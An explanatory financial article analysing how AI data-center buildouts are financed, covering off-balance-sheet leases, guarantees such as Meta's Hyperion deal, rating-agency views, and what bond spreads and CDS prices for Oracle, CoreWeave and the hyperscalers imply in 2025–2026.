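A company that signs a fifteen-year lease on an unfinished data center records no debt until the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the company's accounts. At the handover, the company adds the present value of the rent to its liabilities. Rent of $1 billion a year comes to $15 billion in total, but at an interest rate of 5.4% its present value is about $10.1 billion. *How to Read an AI Headline*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), added up the lease amounts in such notes for seven technology companies. Microsoft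 had the largest total, $329.1 billion around the end of June.

Companies also sign long contracts to buy chips, electricity or computing power. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for an agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it. The buyer normally records a liability only when the supplier delivers. Alphabet had $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content.

Sometimes a separate, special-purpose company borrows to build a data center, which may be its only business, and repays the loan from the rent. If the technology company that rents the building owns only a minority of the venture and doesn't control it, that company normally leaves the loan out of its own accounts.

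If lenders to such a venture doubt that the tenant will pay, a stronger company can guarantee the rent. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building a campus for OpenAI at a former uranium-enrichment site in Ohio. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, agreed in August to pay up to $105 billion if a tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, then shrinks over 20 years.

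Alphabet made a similar promise at TeraWulf, the Bitcoin miner whose bonds Janus Henderson's managers compared with Google's. Alphabet backs part of the rent of TeraWulf's tenant, a start-up called Fluidstack, and has a stake in TeraWulf, Yicai reported. A guarantee can also cover the resale value of a building or its equipment, as Meta's does in Louisiana.

### Hyperion, from lender to tenant

Meta's $27 billion financing of its Hyperion data center in 2025 combines a lease, a guarantee and a special-purpose borrower called Beignet. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture behind the data center and Meta owns 20%, according to Schmedders (2026) in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. The debt equals about 90% of the project's value, so the project must be worth about $30 billion and the owners' share about $3 billion.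 Funds run by the bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the debt.

Meta pays rent to the venture, which uses it to pay the lenders. The project has just $1.12 of cash available for every $1 due on the debt, Schmedders notes, citing *Financing the AI buildout*, a Brookings paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School. If that cash fell by more than about 11%, it would not cover the payments. That margin is thin compared with that of the Equinix bond that Artemis bought, where the loan equals 55% of the property's value. Hyperion's lenders can accept it only because the rent comes from Meta, which S&P rates AA-, so they are relying more on Meta's credit than on the building's value.

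Meta's leases can run until 2049, but it can leave when they come up for renewal every four years. The short terms help keep its recorded debt down, because under US accounting rules a tenant records rent only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay. At a discount rate of 5.4%, the present value of four years' rent is about 29% of the present value of twenty years' rent.

A four-year lease gives little assurance to someone financing a building for more than twenty years, so Meta also guaranteed the resale value. If Meta leaves, the venture puts the assets up for sale, and Meta pays the shortfall if they sell for less than an agreed minimum. Suppose Meta left when the venture still owed $24 billion. The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars.

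| Sale price | Agreed minimum | Meta pays | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 14 | 24 | 10 | 24 |
| 14 | 20 | 6 | 20 |

The lenders lose money if the minimum is below what the venture owes and the sale goes badly, or if Meta can't pay.

The guarantee also takes away much of the freedom that the four-year leases seem to give Meta. Meta would most want to leave if demand for AI collapsed, but a data center would then be worth very little. Meta would stop paying rent but might owe billions of dollars at once. Leaving would cost much less while demand was strong, when Meta would have less reason to do it.

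Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. This follows the accounting rules for a tenant's guarantee of this kind, and Meta may well be right about the odds. But Meta would also record nothing if it had a one-in-five chance of having to pay $10 billion, an expected cost of $2 billion.

Meta has since repeated the arrangement in El Paso, Texas. It owns 20% of that venture too, and funds run by BlackRock own the rest. A vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds to help build the campus.

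### Adding up the commitments

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve's financial stability report examined borrowing for data centers for the first time. It counted more than $1 trillion of leases not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). Morgan Stanley had reached a similar total in August, according to 金融界's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026). 刘 reported a much higher count from JPMorgan.

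| Who counted | Companies | Commitments | Recorded debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, August | Five hyperscalers | Over $2.7 trillion | |
| Morgan Stanley, August | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Over $3.1 trillion | |
| Federal Reserve, November | The same seven | Over $3 trillion | Expected to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026 |
| Cape Fear Advisors, November | The same seven | $3.18 trillion | |
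| Moody's, November | Five hyperscalers | About $2.8 trillion | About $770 billion, adjusted |
| JPMorgan, November | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others | About $4.49 trillion | About $758 billion of long-term debt and leases |

JPMorgan counts $758 billion of recorded debt and leases, which is close to Moody's figure for the five hyperscalers, so the two probably cover similar companies. But its total for commitments is $1.7 trillion higher than Moody's. Even if JPMorgan also included Nvidia and Broadcom, commitments would have had to grow by about 40% since the middle of the year to reach that total. New contracts, including Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, explain some of that growth, but JPMorgan probably also defines commitments more broadly.

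The $4.49 trillion is nearly six times the recorded debt, but that ratio greatly overstates how indebted the companies are. A company that has sold a bond already has the money and must repay it, while one that has ordered chips will pay when it gets them and may then earn something from them. The Fed warns that its own total is "not directly comparable" with debt.

Purchase contracts make up about 61% of Cape Fear Advisors' total, and analysts have already included many of these purchases in their capex forecasts. If Amazon has ordered $30 billion of chips for 2027, for example, an analyst who subtracts the chips from that year's cash flow and also adds the order to today's debt counts the same $30 billion twice. S&P expects six hyperscalers to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and other AI assets between 2025 and 2030, Jones reported, so they would be expected to order some of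 those assets in advance.

Totals that include suppliers may also count some spending twice. When a hyperscaler orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders parts to make them, the seven-company total can include both contracts, even though much of the money is the same.

Discounted at 5.4%, $1 trillion of lease payments that began in two years and ran for fifteen would be worth about $600 billion today. Adding that to Moody's $770 billion gives $1.37 trillion. With EBITDA of $800 billion, the figure assumed earlier for 2026, leverage would rise from about 1.0 to 1.7. The increase is large, but the ratio would still be modest, and it excludes whatever the leased data centers will earn.

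Guarantees are by far the smallest part of the total. Cape Fear Advisors found $115 billion of them, or about 4%, even counting each at the maximum the guarantor could have to pay. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee would raise that to $220 billion, or about 7%. Alphabet had $51.4 billion in guarantees and Meta had $28 billion. Paying Alphabet's guarantees in full would take less than four months of its operating cash flow, based on its latest yearly figure.

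Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, warned that a shortage of liquidity could quickly turn about $3 trillion of commitments into real liabilities, 刘 reported. Most of the total will become liabilities whether or not liquidity runs short, as suppliers deliver chips and developers finish buildings. A shortage could, however, make some guarantees fall due if weaker tenants were unable to refinance their debts.

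### How much spending could still stop

Morgan Stanley equated the hyperscalers' $2.7 trillion with about three years of their operating cash flow. Moody's figures put it closer to four years, since the five companies and CoreWeave generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June. A payment schedule would be more useful to creditors because it would show how quickly the companies could cut back.

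Suppose that the $1.8 trillion of Moody's total that isn't leases consists entirely of capex and falls due evenly over three years. Then $600 billion of each year's spending is already fixed. If total capex is $1 trillion, close to Moody's forecast for 2027, the companies could cancel up to $400 billion. (Some of the contracts are for electricity or content and may run much longer, so the true room for cuts is probably larger.)

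In the earlier calculation, where EBITDA grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, the companies could keep their debt to $900 billion only by cutting capex by about $120 billion in 2027, $294 billion in 2028 and $541 billion in 2029. With $600 billion a year already committed, they could make the first two cuts, but they could make the third only if some of their contracts had ended and they had not replaced them. Commitments on this scale therefore leave the companies room to limit their debt, provided that executives stop signing new contracts soon after earnings disappoint.

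### What the rating agencies count

S&P is likely to downgrade a company if it expects the company's leverage, including leases and power contracts, to stay above the limit for its rating. Oracle's limit of 4.5 is much higher than Meta's because Oracle has the lowest investment-grade rating, while Meta's rating is far better.

When S&P warned of unseen liabilities on 19 October, its analyst Mark Habib said the agency can miss an obligation if the hyperscaler doesn't report it and S&P hasn't rated the deal. He had no estimate of the unseen amount. He still saw no major conflict between the ratings and the recent fall in AI bond prices, because ratings are based on a longer time horizon than prices. Further increases in investment or tougher competition for revenue could change his mind.

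S&P's negative outlook on Meta eleven days later had more to do with obligations it could see. Meta's leverage was about 0.1 in 2025 and could pass 1.0, the limit for its AA- rating, as early as 2027. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending*, attributes the rise largely to Meta's leasing of data-center capacity. S&P forecasts the following, in billions of dollars:

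| Year | Meta's capex | Free operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 140 | −22 |
| 2027 | Over 225 | −71 |
| 2028 | 252 | −39 |

A rough calculation supports the emphasis on leases. Meta's cash shortfalls for 2026 and 2027 total $93 billion. If Meta borrowed all of that and its EBITDA reached $150 billion in 2027, its leverage would rise by about 0.6, to roughly 0.7 times EBITDA. Leases and similar obligations would have to make up most of the remaining 0.3, which is about $45 billion. Meta's share sales reduce how much it needs to borrow, so leases would have to account for even more.

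Meta may also find it harder than its rivals to fill a data center it no longer needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent capacity to AI developers and other companies, while Meta relies on better advertising and new apps such as Muse. S&P could not yet say when those apps would produce returns. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that its AI investments were already producing stronger engagement and better returns for businesses.

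S&P may take up to two years to decide whether to downgrade Meta. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) points out that Meta's AA- is the fourth-highest grade and that a one-notch cut would leave the company well inside investment grade. S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook too, in July 2025, and downgraded it a year later. S&P projects that cloud infrastructure will grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028, according to PPC Land. Oracle must pay for that infrastructure upfront and earn the money back over multiyear contracts. S&P also lowered Oracle's short-term rating, which applies to debts due within about a year.

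Moody's was less worried about the largest companies. On 30 November it judged that most of them could take on more debt and expected demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027. It expected shortages of chips and power to make construction slower and more expensive. It saw more risk for lenders to data centers, and for smaller cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside money, 界面新闻 reported. *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)* (Rahman, 2026) notes that Moody's affirmed Meta's rating in February at Aa3, its equivalent of AA-, with a stable outlook.

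Moody's debt figure will rise as the leases begin, even if the companies sell no bonds. If a third of the $1 trillion of leases began in 2027 and each ran for fifteen years, they would add about $225 billion to the $770 billion. An investor comparing the companies' leverage over time could mistake that increase for new borrowing, although the companies committed to the leases years earlier.

In mid-2026, Fitch rated Amazon lower than S&P did but rated Oracle higher. Goldman Sachs's credit strategists think the hyperscalers' high ratings give them some cushion for their off-balance-sheet commitments, Yicai reported. Oracle's rating leaves it very little of that cushion.

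### Many lenders, few tenants

Karl Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School in Switzerland, argues that investors who hold several AI deals may be less diversified than they think. An investor might own Meta's bonds, Beignet's debt for the Louisiana project and Sopaipilla's debt for the El Paso project. The borrowers are legally separate, but all three investments depend on Meta. When S&P changed Meta's outlook to negative, it did the same for Beignet and Sopaipilla.

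Suppose a fund makes five equal loans, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the loans are independent, the chance that at least three of them fail is about 0.1%. If all five depend on one tenant and fail together when it does, the chance is 5%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a loss large enough to threaten the fund is about forty times as likely when the loans share a tenant.

According to Schmedders, a slowdown in AI investment could become a wider credit problem even if no one defaulted. If a large tenant cut its spending plans, investors might mark down the shares, bonds and private loans that depend on it. Lenders would then hesitate to finance new projects or refinance loans as they fell due.

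CoreWeave shows how a company's dependence on one customer can put distant investors at risk. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave's lenders have included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, as well as the Canadian pension manager CDPQ. One of its loans lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave will need renewals or new customers to repay it. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. That would help if CoreWeave lost a single customer, but in a general slump Nvidia's own sales would fall just as CoreWeave and others asked it to pay.

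The S&P action is stronger evidence of shared exposure than of a credit crisis. A rating that depends on Meta's rent and guarantee should move with Meta's own rating, and a lender loses no money from a negative outlook if Meta keeps paying. An insurer that holds Beignet's debt until repayment can ignore a fall in its price. Pimco also sold about half of its Beignet holding and half of a $10 billion investment in an Oracle data center, both at a profit. Bond prices later fell, though, and other large holders may have more trouble finding buyers.

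Shared exposure appears to be common well beyond the bond market, based on the Fed's figures. The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-center developers, special-purpose borrowers, private credit vehicles and utilities. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that selloffs can be worse when investors can't tell who bears the risk. When the Fed surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% listed AI among the notable threats to financial stability, up from half in May.

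Trouble at a developer could also affect owners of a hyperscaler's ordinary bonds, even though they never lent to the developer. If developers could no longer borrow, the hyperscaler would have to accept fewer data centers or pay for them itself, probably by selling more bonds.

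## Whether dearer borrowing shows doubt about AI or a glut of bonds

In the autumn of 2025 Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed at average interest rates below 5%, according to *Mega-issuance and the AI arms race*, a Janus Henderson note by Ware, Donahue and Talaga (2025). The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reported that a year later even Meta had to offer more than 7%. Much of the increase came from the rise in the yield on ten-year US government bonds, from a little over 4% to more than 5.3%. The rest came from wider spreads over government bonds. Spreads may have widened because investors think AI companies have become more likely to default or lose their ratings, or because the companies are selling more bonds than investors want at the old price.

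If borrowing costs more because creditors doubt that AI spending will pay off, the proof of good returns they are asking for should bring spreads down. It would do much less if the cause is that they already own too many of these bonds, and it might even encourage the companies to borrow more.

### What each explanation predicts

A glut can raise yields even if nobody has changed their mind about the borrower. Many pension funds and insurers limit each borrower to 2% or 3% of their assets, Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told CTV News in August 2026. For example, an insurer with $10 billion in assets, a 2.5% limit and $240 million of Amazon's bonds could buy only $10 million more, however much it trusted Amazon. When such buyers reach their limits, Amazon must offer a higher yield to attract investors who didn't want its bonds at the old one.

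| | If investors doubt AI | If there are too many bonds |
|---|---|---|
| CDS prices | Rise about as much as bond spreads | Rise less than bond spreads |
| Safe and weak borrowers | Weak borrowers' spreads widen most | The heaviest borrowers' spreads widen most, even if they are safe |
| Companies outside technology | Little change, except at AI's suppliers | Wider spreads if buyers are short of money, narrower ones if buyers are only avoiding AI bonds |
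| Share prices | Fall with bond prices | Little change |

These predictions overlap somewhat. A company that sells more bonds also owes more, which makes default somewhat more likely. An investor who owns too many Oracle bonds may buy default protection instead of selling them, so a glut can also raise CDS prices.

### From November 2025 to September 2026

Alphabet and Meta paid new-issue concessions of 10 to 15 basis points in their large bond sales of autumn 2025. The average investment-grade spread widened from 74 basis points in mid-September to 84 on 7 November. Technology companies rated triple-B had been paying 12 basis points less than other non-financial companies with that rating, but within seven weeks they were paying about the same. Ware and colleagues attributed this to supply alone and saw no sign that the borrowers' finances had deteriorated. By the end of June 2026 the triple-B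 technology companies were paying 21 basis points more than industrial companies, a swing of 33 basis points in about nine months.

Investors were already treating Oracle differently. Axios reported in November of that year that Oracle's credit risk had risen faster than the market's, and that Bank of America thought investors feared technology companies might lack the cash for the AI race. Yet Meta had just received orders for four times the amount of bonds it was selling.

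The volume of bonds alone doesn't easily explain borrowing costs in the first half of 2026. Lenders became more confident in CoreWeave, a weak borrower, while the hyperscalers, which are safer, borrowed at a record pace. The price of five-year protection against a CoreWeave default fell by 49% from its December peak, to a low of 452 basis points. In June a subsidiary of Applied Digital, a data-center developer, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds to build more capacity for CoreWeave. The bonds yielded 7%, compared with 10% in November for an earlier part of the same project, and orders were five times the amount on sale, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*.

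In July the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached 198 basis points, then a record. S&P had cut Oracle's rating the week before and said it had repeatedly underestimated how much the company must spend upfront. *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, by 赵 for the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, reported that technology shares were also falling on the day of the record because a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, had made investors question what existing AI products were worth. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) also linked Oracle's record to cheap Chinese models, which might make renting out computing power less profitable. The record reflected doubt about AI's returns and had little to do with how many bonds Oracle was selling.

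For the strongest companies, however, signs of a glut were clearer in August. Technology bonds paid an average spread of 89 basis points, nine more than the whole investment-grade market, according to CTV News. Amazon's long-dated bonds paid about 120, roughly twice what analysts thought they would have paid a year earlier. Neil Sutherland, who runs US bond investing at Schroders, said that for companies such as Amazon and Google it was "not really a credit issue" and that investors wanted a premium to absorb so much debt.

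Alphabet's concession that month was 10 to 15 basis points, the same as in November 2025. Its borrowing costs could still have been rising, because the concession came on top of the yield on its existing bonds, which had fallen in price since then. A borrower that pays 10 basis points extra at each of four sales could end up with a spread 40 basis points wider if the spread on its old bonds widens to match the new ones each time.

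In September Reuters described a bond market split between AI-related borrowers and others. Spreads on AI-related bonds averaged about 115 basis points, by Goldman Sachs's measure, compared with 78 for investment-grade bonds overall. (August's figure of 89 covered technology companies in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 115.) The insurance broker Aon received $65 billion of orders for the $13.5 billion it was borrowing for an acquisition, and the strong demand narrowed the spread on its thirty-year bond by 35 basis points during the sale. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said that buyers still had cash but increasingly preferred to invest it outside AI.

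Investors seem to have had enough money but little room for more debt from a few companies. If they had been short of money, Aon should have struggled too. Moran noted that some investors were close to their limits once they counted the debt of data-center vehicles together with the debt of the technology company behind them. An investor who owns Beignet's bonds may therefore have less room for Meta's own.

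The portfolio managers Reuters interviewed weren't worried about default. But Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory in London, cited the coming supply of bonds and "the lack of visibility into that return on invested capital" as reasons to be selective. Investors can therefore want higher yields because the companies' returns on investment are uncertain, even when they expect to be repaid in full.

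### The October sell-off

In October investors sold the bonds that finance particular data centers, including some with very strong tenants. 赵, in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*, gave these prices from a Financial Times report, in cents per dollar of face value:

| Bonds | Tenant | Price in mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | About 92 |
| Hut 8's Texas project | Nvidia | About 92 |
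| QTS's Project Excalibur, Georgia | Microsoft | Below 88 |
| Oracle's AI campus, Michigan | Oracle | 87 |
| CoreWeave's own bonds | | Below 80 |

Hyperion's bonds had traded above face value in early July. About $18 billion of loans tied to an Oracle data center in New Mexico also fell to distressed prices, after local opposition and a delay in its power supply permit.

The selling followed bad news about AI companies' income. OpenAI had postponed its share listing until 2027 and disclosed revenue well below investors' expectations, and Anthropic's growth had slowed. None of this added to the supply of data-center bonds. Nvidia lost about $270 billion of market value in a week, so shareholders were reacting too. That week Gartner, a technology research firm, estimated that data-center operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to earn a reasonable return, and forecast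 that they would get at most $3.6 trillion.

Doubt about the tenants can't explain all of these prices. Microsoft has a higher credit rating than Meta, but the bonds that depend on Microsoft's rent were cheaper than those that depend on Meta's. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at Allianz, thought lenders had charged too little for the risk that a project would run late, and pointed to delays in power supply and construction. Tom Murphy, who runs US investment-grade credit at Columbia Threadneedle, said local opposition made operating data centers more valuable. Both comments suggest that lenders were worried about unfinished buildings, regardless of the tenant.

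Government yields had also risen. In August the investment-grade index yielded 5.4% with a spread of about 80 basis points, so comparable government bonds must have yielded about 4.6%. By early October the ten-year government yield was above 5.3%. A rise of 0.7 percentage points cuts the price of a bond with a duration of 8 by between 5% and 6%, which could account for most of the fall in Hyperion's bonds. The same rise would explain only about three cents of the fall in CoreWeave's bonds, which mature much sooner.

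### Goldman's warning in November

On 3 November Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, warned that spreads were more likely to widen than to narrow before early December. Her argument was mainly about supply, according to the fullest account of it, Wallstreetcn's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). The five hyperscalers had sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week, partly to raise money early for 2027. Concessions on AI-related sales averaged about 18 basis points in the first days of November, compared with about 8 since the start of 2025. Other borrowers were paying less than 7. The November average is based on very few sales, but it is well above anything the strongest companies had paid before.

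According to the same account, Microsoft was among the borrowers, selling more than $25 billion of dollar bonds, its first since 2017, less than a day after Goldman judged that the company wouldn't need to borrow that quarter. Brill's count for 2026 includes no Microsoft sale, but its $229 billion total matches Goldman's count before 29 October, so it probably stops there. If even Microsoft may unexpectedly sell that much debt, investors have reason to keep room in their portfolios for such sales and to demand higher yields for doing so. Nick Elfner, co-head of research at Breckinridge Capital Advisors, told Reuters in September that surprise sales undermine confidence and raise the cost of later ones.

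Lynam's case also included some doubt about AI. Goldman thought evidence of AI revenue before 2028 was crucial to the companies' credit ratings. It expected any decline in ratings to be slow, like the one drug companies saw a decade earlier, and did not think a downgrade of several notches would shut the companies out of the bond market.

On 4 November, the day before shares plunged, the overall investment-grade spread was about 89 basis points, just below its March peak of 93. Goldman expected it to pass that peak, then narrow a little by the end of the year because companies sell few bonds in December. But in late November the overall spread was still in the high 70s. Either it had narrowed by about 10 basis points despite the fall in shares, or the two figures come from different indexes. Either way, there is no sign that buyers were deserting corporate bonds in general.

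The calm in Bloomberg's US index is weak evidence about the hyperscalers, which make up 4.85% of it. If their spreads widened by 50 basis points, the index's average spread would rise by only 2.4 basis points.

The price of default protection on the weaker AI companies moved the other way. Protection on Oracle cost 356 basis points on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). Protection on CoreWeave reached a record 1,314 basis points the same day, according to Prior's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (2026). The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), which draws on Reuters, described a widening gap between companies that pay for AI from established earnings and those that rely on future revenue. It also reported that AI companies' bonds had fallen along with shares since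 October because investors feared that returns would come too slowly to justify the debt.

On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and the price of insuring its debt rose by 21 basis points to 385. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

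### What a CDS price implies about default

Suppose an investor sells one year's protection on $100 of CoreWeave's debt at 1,100 basis points. The seller collects $11. If CoreWeave defaults and its lenders lose 60% of their money, the seller pays $60. The seller breaks even if the chance of default is 11 in 60, or 18.3%. In general,

yearly default intensity ≈ CDS price / share of value lost in default.

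Default intensity is the rate at which surviving companies default. If it stays at 18.3% a year, the chance of surviving five years is e^(−5 × 0.183), or 40%, so the chance of default is 60%. For Oracle at 300 basis points, the intensity is 3/60, or 5% a year, which gives a 22% chance of default within five years.

| Company and date | CDS price (basis points) | Implied chance of default in five years |
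|---|---|---|
| Oracle, November 2025 | 80 | 6% |
| Oracle, July 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Oracle, 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |
| CoreWeave, December 2025 | About 890 | 52% |
| CoreWeave, June 2026 | 452 | 31% |
| CoreWeave, 25 November 2026 | 1,314 | 67% |

The implied chance of default depends on the assumed loss. With CoreWeave at 1,100, a loss of 55% implies a 63% chance of default, close to the 64% that 刘 reported from a published model. A loss of 80% would imply only 50%, because each default would cost the seller more, so it would take fewer defaults to use up the premium.

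All these figures probably overstate how many defaults investors expect, because CDS prices include the seller's reward for bearing risk. That reward may be large, since Oracle or CoreWeave would be most likely to fail in an AI slump, when the seller's other investments would be losing money too. Nobody can directly observe how much of the price is reward, but if Oracle's true default intensity were 2% a year, for example, expected losses would account for 120 of the 300 basis points and the seller's reward for the other 180. The chance of default within five years would then be about 10% instead of 22%.

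The overstatement can be large, as it is for Nvidia. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that protection against default cost about eight times as much for CoreWeave as for Nvidia in early November. If CoreWeave's price was 1,100 basis points, Nvidia's was about 138, which implies an 11% chance of default within five years. *Credit Default Swaps for Oracle, Broadcom, and Nvidia continue to widen out* (Mark, 2026) gave about 8% in October. Companies rated as highly as Nvidia have hardly ever defaulted within five years, and Nvidia is extremely profitable.

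Demand for hedges can raise the price further. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that in October investors were buying up protection against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. A bank that has lent heavily to Oracle may overpay for protection because it needs to reduce its exposure. The level of a CDS price is therefore a poor guide to the chance of default, but a large change in it is harder to dismiss. Oracle's price rose almost fivefold in thirteen months. Part of that rise may reflect a larger reward for bearing risk, but it is hard to believe that investors' view of Oracle stayed the same.

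### Strong borrowers, Oracle and the neoclouds

For Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, the glut explains most of the wider spread. Amazon's long bonds paid about 60 basis points more in July 2026 than they would have a year earlier. If default risk alone explained that increase, and investors expected to lose 60% in a default, they would have to think Amazon's annual chance of default had risen by one percentage point. None of the managers quoted above believes it has risen nearly that much. Russell Brownback of BlackRock attributed the widening to supply and demand.

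A glut of bonds explains Meta's borrowing costs less well. Ehsan found that lenders charged Meta about 1.4 times as much as Alphabet in the November euro sales. Alphabet had sold far more bonds in 2026, so volume alone would have made its borrowing more expensive than Meta's. Meta has the lower rating, a negative outlook from S&P and no cloud business to show what its data centers earn, so investors are probably charging it more partly because they doubt its AI spending will pay off.

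With Oracle, doubt seems to be the larger part. The price of credit default swaps (CDS), which insure its debt against default, jumped after news about Chinese models and OpenAI's revenue, and Oracle's shares fell at the same time. A glut of Oracle's bonds should have made them cheap compared with the swaps. But subtracting the CDS price of 3.85% from the 8.47% yield on its 2031 bonds leaves 4.62%, which is probably about what the US government was paying to borrow. The bonds therefore seem to offer no extra yield for being plentiful. This test can't rule out a glut, because traders who see cheap bonds can buy them together with swaps, which brings the two prices back into line. Oracle also had more bonds in Bloomberg's investment-grade index in July than any other company outside finance, so many funds must already have owned a lot of them.

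The neoclouds' borrowing costs mostly reflect doubt about AI. CoreWeave's CDS price halved while hyperscalers were issuing large amounts of bonds, then nearly tripled after disappointing news from AI developers. Its bond due in 2032 has a 9.625% coupon and yielded more than 16% in early November, which puts its price at about 77 cents on the dollar. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that a CDS price of 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*).

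CoreWeave replied that its $104 billion of contracted revenue could cover its debts, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). That is about twice its $51 billion of debt and other obligations. But CoreWeave has to build the capacity and pay for power and staff before it can collect the money, and some of its debts may fall due first. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, on a day when its bonds yielded almost 15%. Huang is not a neutral judge, because Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and has promised to buy its spare capacity.

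Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently before 2030. This would not necessarily hurt lenders, because a neocloud also loses its independence when a stronger company buys it, and that might make its debt safer.

Investors seem to read CoreWeave's troubles as news about the whole sector. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) described the company as a possible early warning for the broader AI trade. The evidence so far suggests that doubts about CoreWeave spread readily to Oracle and to unfinished data centers, but much less to Alphabet or Microsoft.

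### Other companies and the US government

The AI boom has so far cost companies outside AI little, and it may have helped some of them. Aon found eager buyers partly because its bonds gave investors a way to avoid technology. Goldman's figures suggest a small cost to the wider market earlier in the year. By early November, investment-grade dollar bonds had returned 0.1% more than government bonds in 2026. Ten months of an 80-basis-point spread should have earned about 0.7%, so wider spreads must have cost investors about 0.6%. Given the index's duration of 6.4, a loss of that size means spreads had widened by roughly 9 basis points.

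Sutherland said the effect could grow. When Amazon's bonds pay more than the market average, bonds from ordinary companies look expensive beside them. If enough investors switch to Amazon's bonds, those companies will have to pay more to borrow too.

Some analysts think AI borrowing is also pushing up the government's interest rates. An investor who would have bought a Treasury bond "might decide to buy Microsoft" instead, Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told the news agency AFP in October. In the same report, the fund-raising adviser Chris Della Fave estimated that AI companies account for about a quarter of new corporate bonds, up from 4% two years earlier. This effect is plausible, but neither Malek nor Della Fave estimated how far AI had raised Treasury yields. The government borrows roughly $2 trillion a year, and AFP also blamed inflation caused by the war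 against Iran and high energy prices. AI debt is probably a minor cause of the rise, with its largest effect on long-term bonds, which pension funds and insurers can buy from either the government or companies such as Amazon.

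## What lenders now ask for and whether it slows borrowing

Investors who finance a single data center can set conditions before lending. According to Brill, they increasingly want faster repayment of principal, finished projects rather than ones under construction, stronger leases and more collateral. Buyers of a hyperscaler's ordinary bonds get almost none of this and have to rely mainly on price. This helps explain why tougher lenders have so far affected small companies much more than the largest ones.

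### What each term does

Suppose a company buys AI chips for $125 million and borrows $100 million of the price. The chips lose $25 million of resale value a year. One lender would let the company repay all the principal after four years, while another would require it to repay $25 million of principal each year. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars and excludes interest.

| End of year | Resale value of the chips | Owed if all principal is due at the end | Owed with yearly repayment |
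|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 25 |

If the borrower fails after two years, the patient lender sells the chips for $75 million and loses $25 million. The other lender is owed only $50 million and would recover it all even if the chips sold for a third less than that $75 million.

Faster repayment also reduces how much a project can borrow, and by far more than a slightly higher interest rate does. Say a contract leaves a developer with $30 million a year for debt payments, and lenders charge 8%. Over ten years that income supports a loan of $201 million, but over seven years it supports only $156 million, or 22% less. If the developer kept the ten-year loan but paid 8.5%, the amount it could borrow would fall by only 2%.

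Bond investors prefer finished buildings, which have power and usually a tenant who pays rent. A year's delay in construction on $1 billion borrowed at 8% adds $80 million of interest with no rent to cover it. But if investors wait until the building is ready, the developer must finance construction with more of its own money or with a short loan that it hopes to repay from a later bond sale. In October the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the high-yield bond market waited for the US midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). In the newsletter's view, neoclouds were stuck at the next step, finding long-term money to replace such loans. Waiting for finished projects thus moves the construction risk to banks and adds the risk that nobody will refinance the loan when it falls due.

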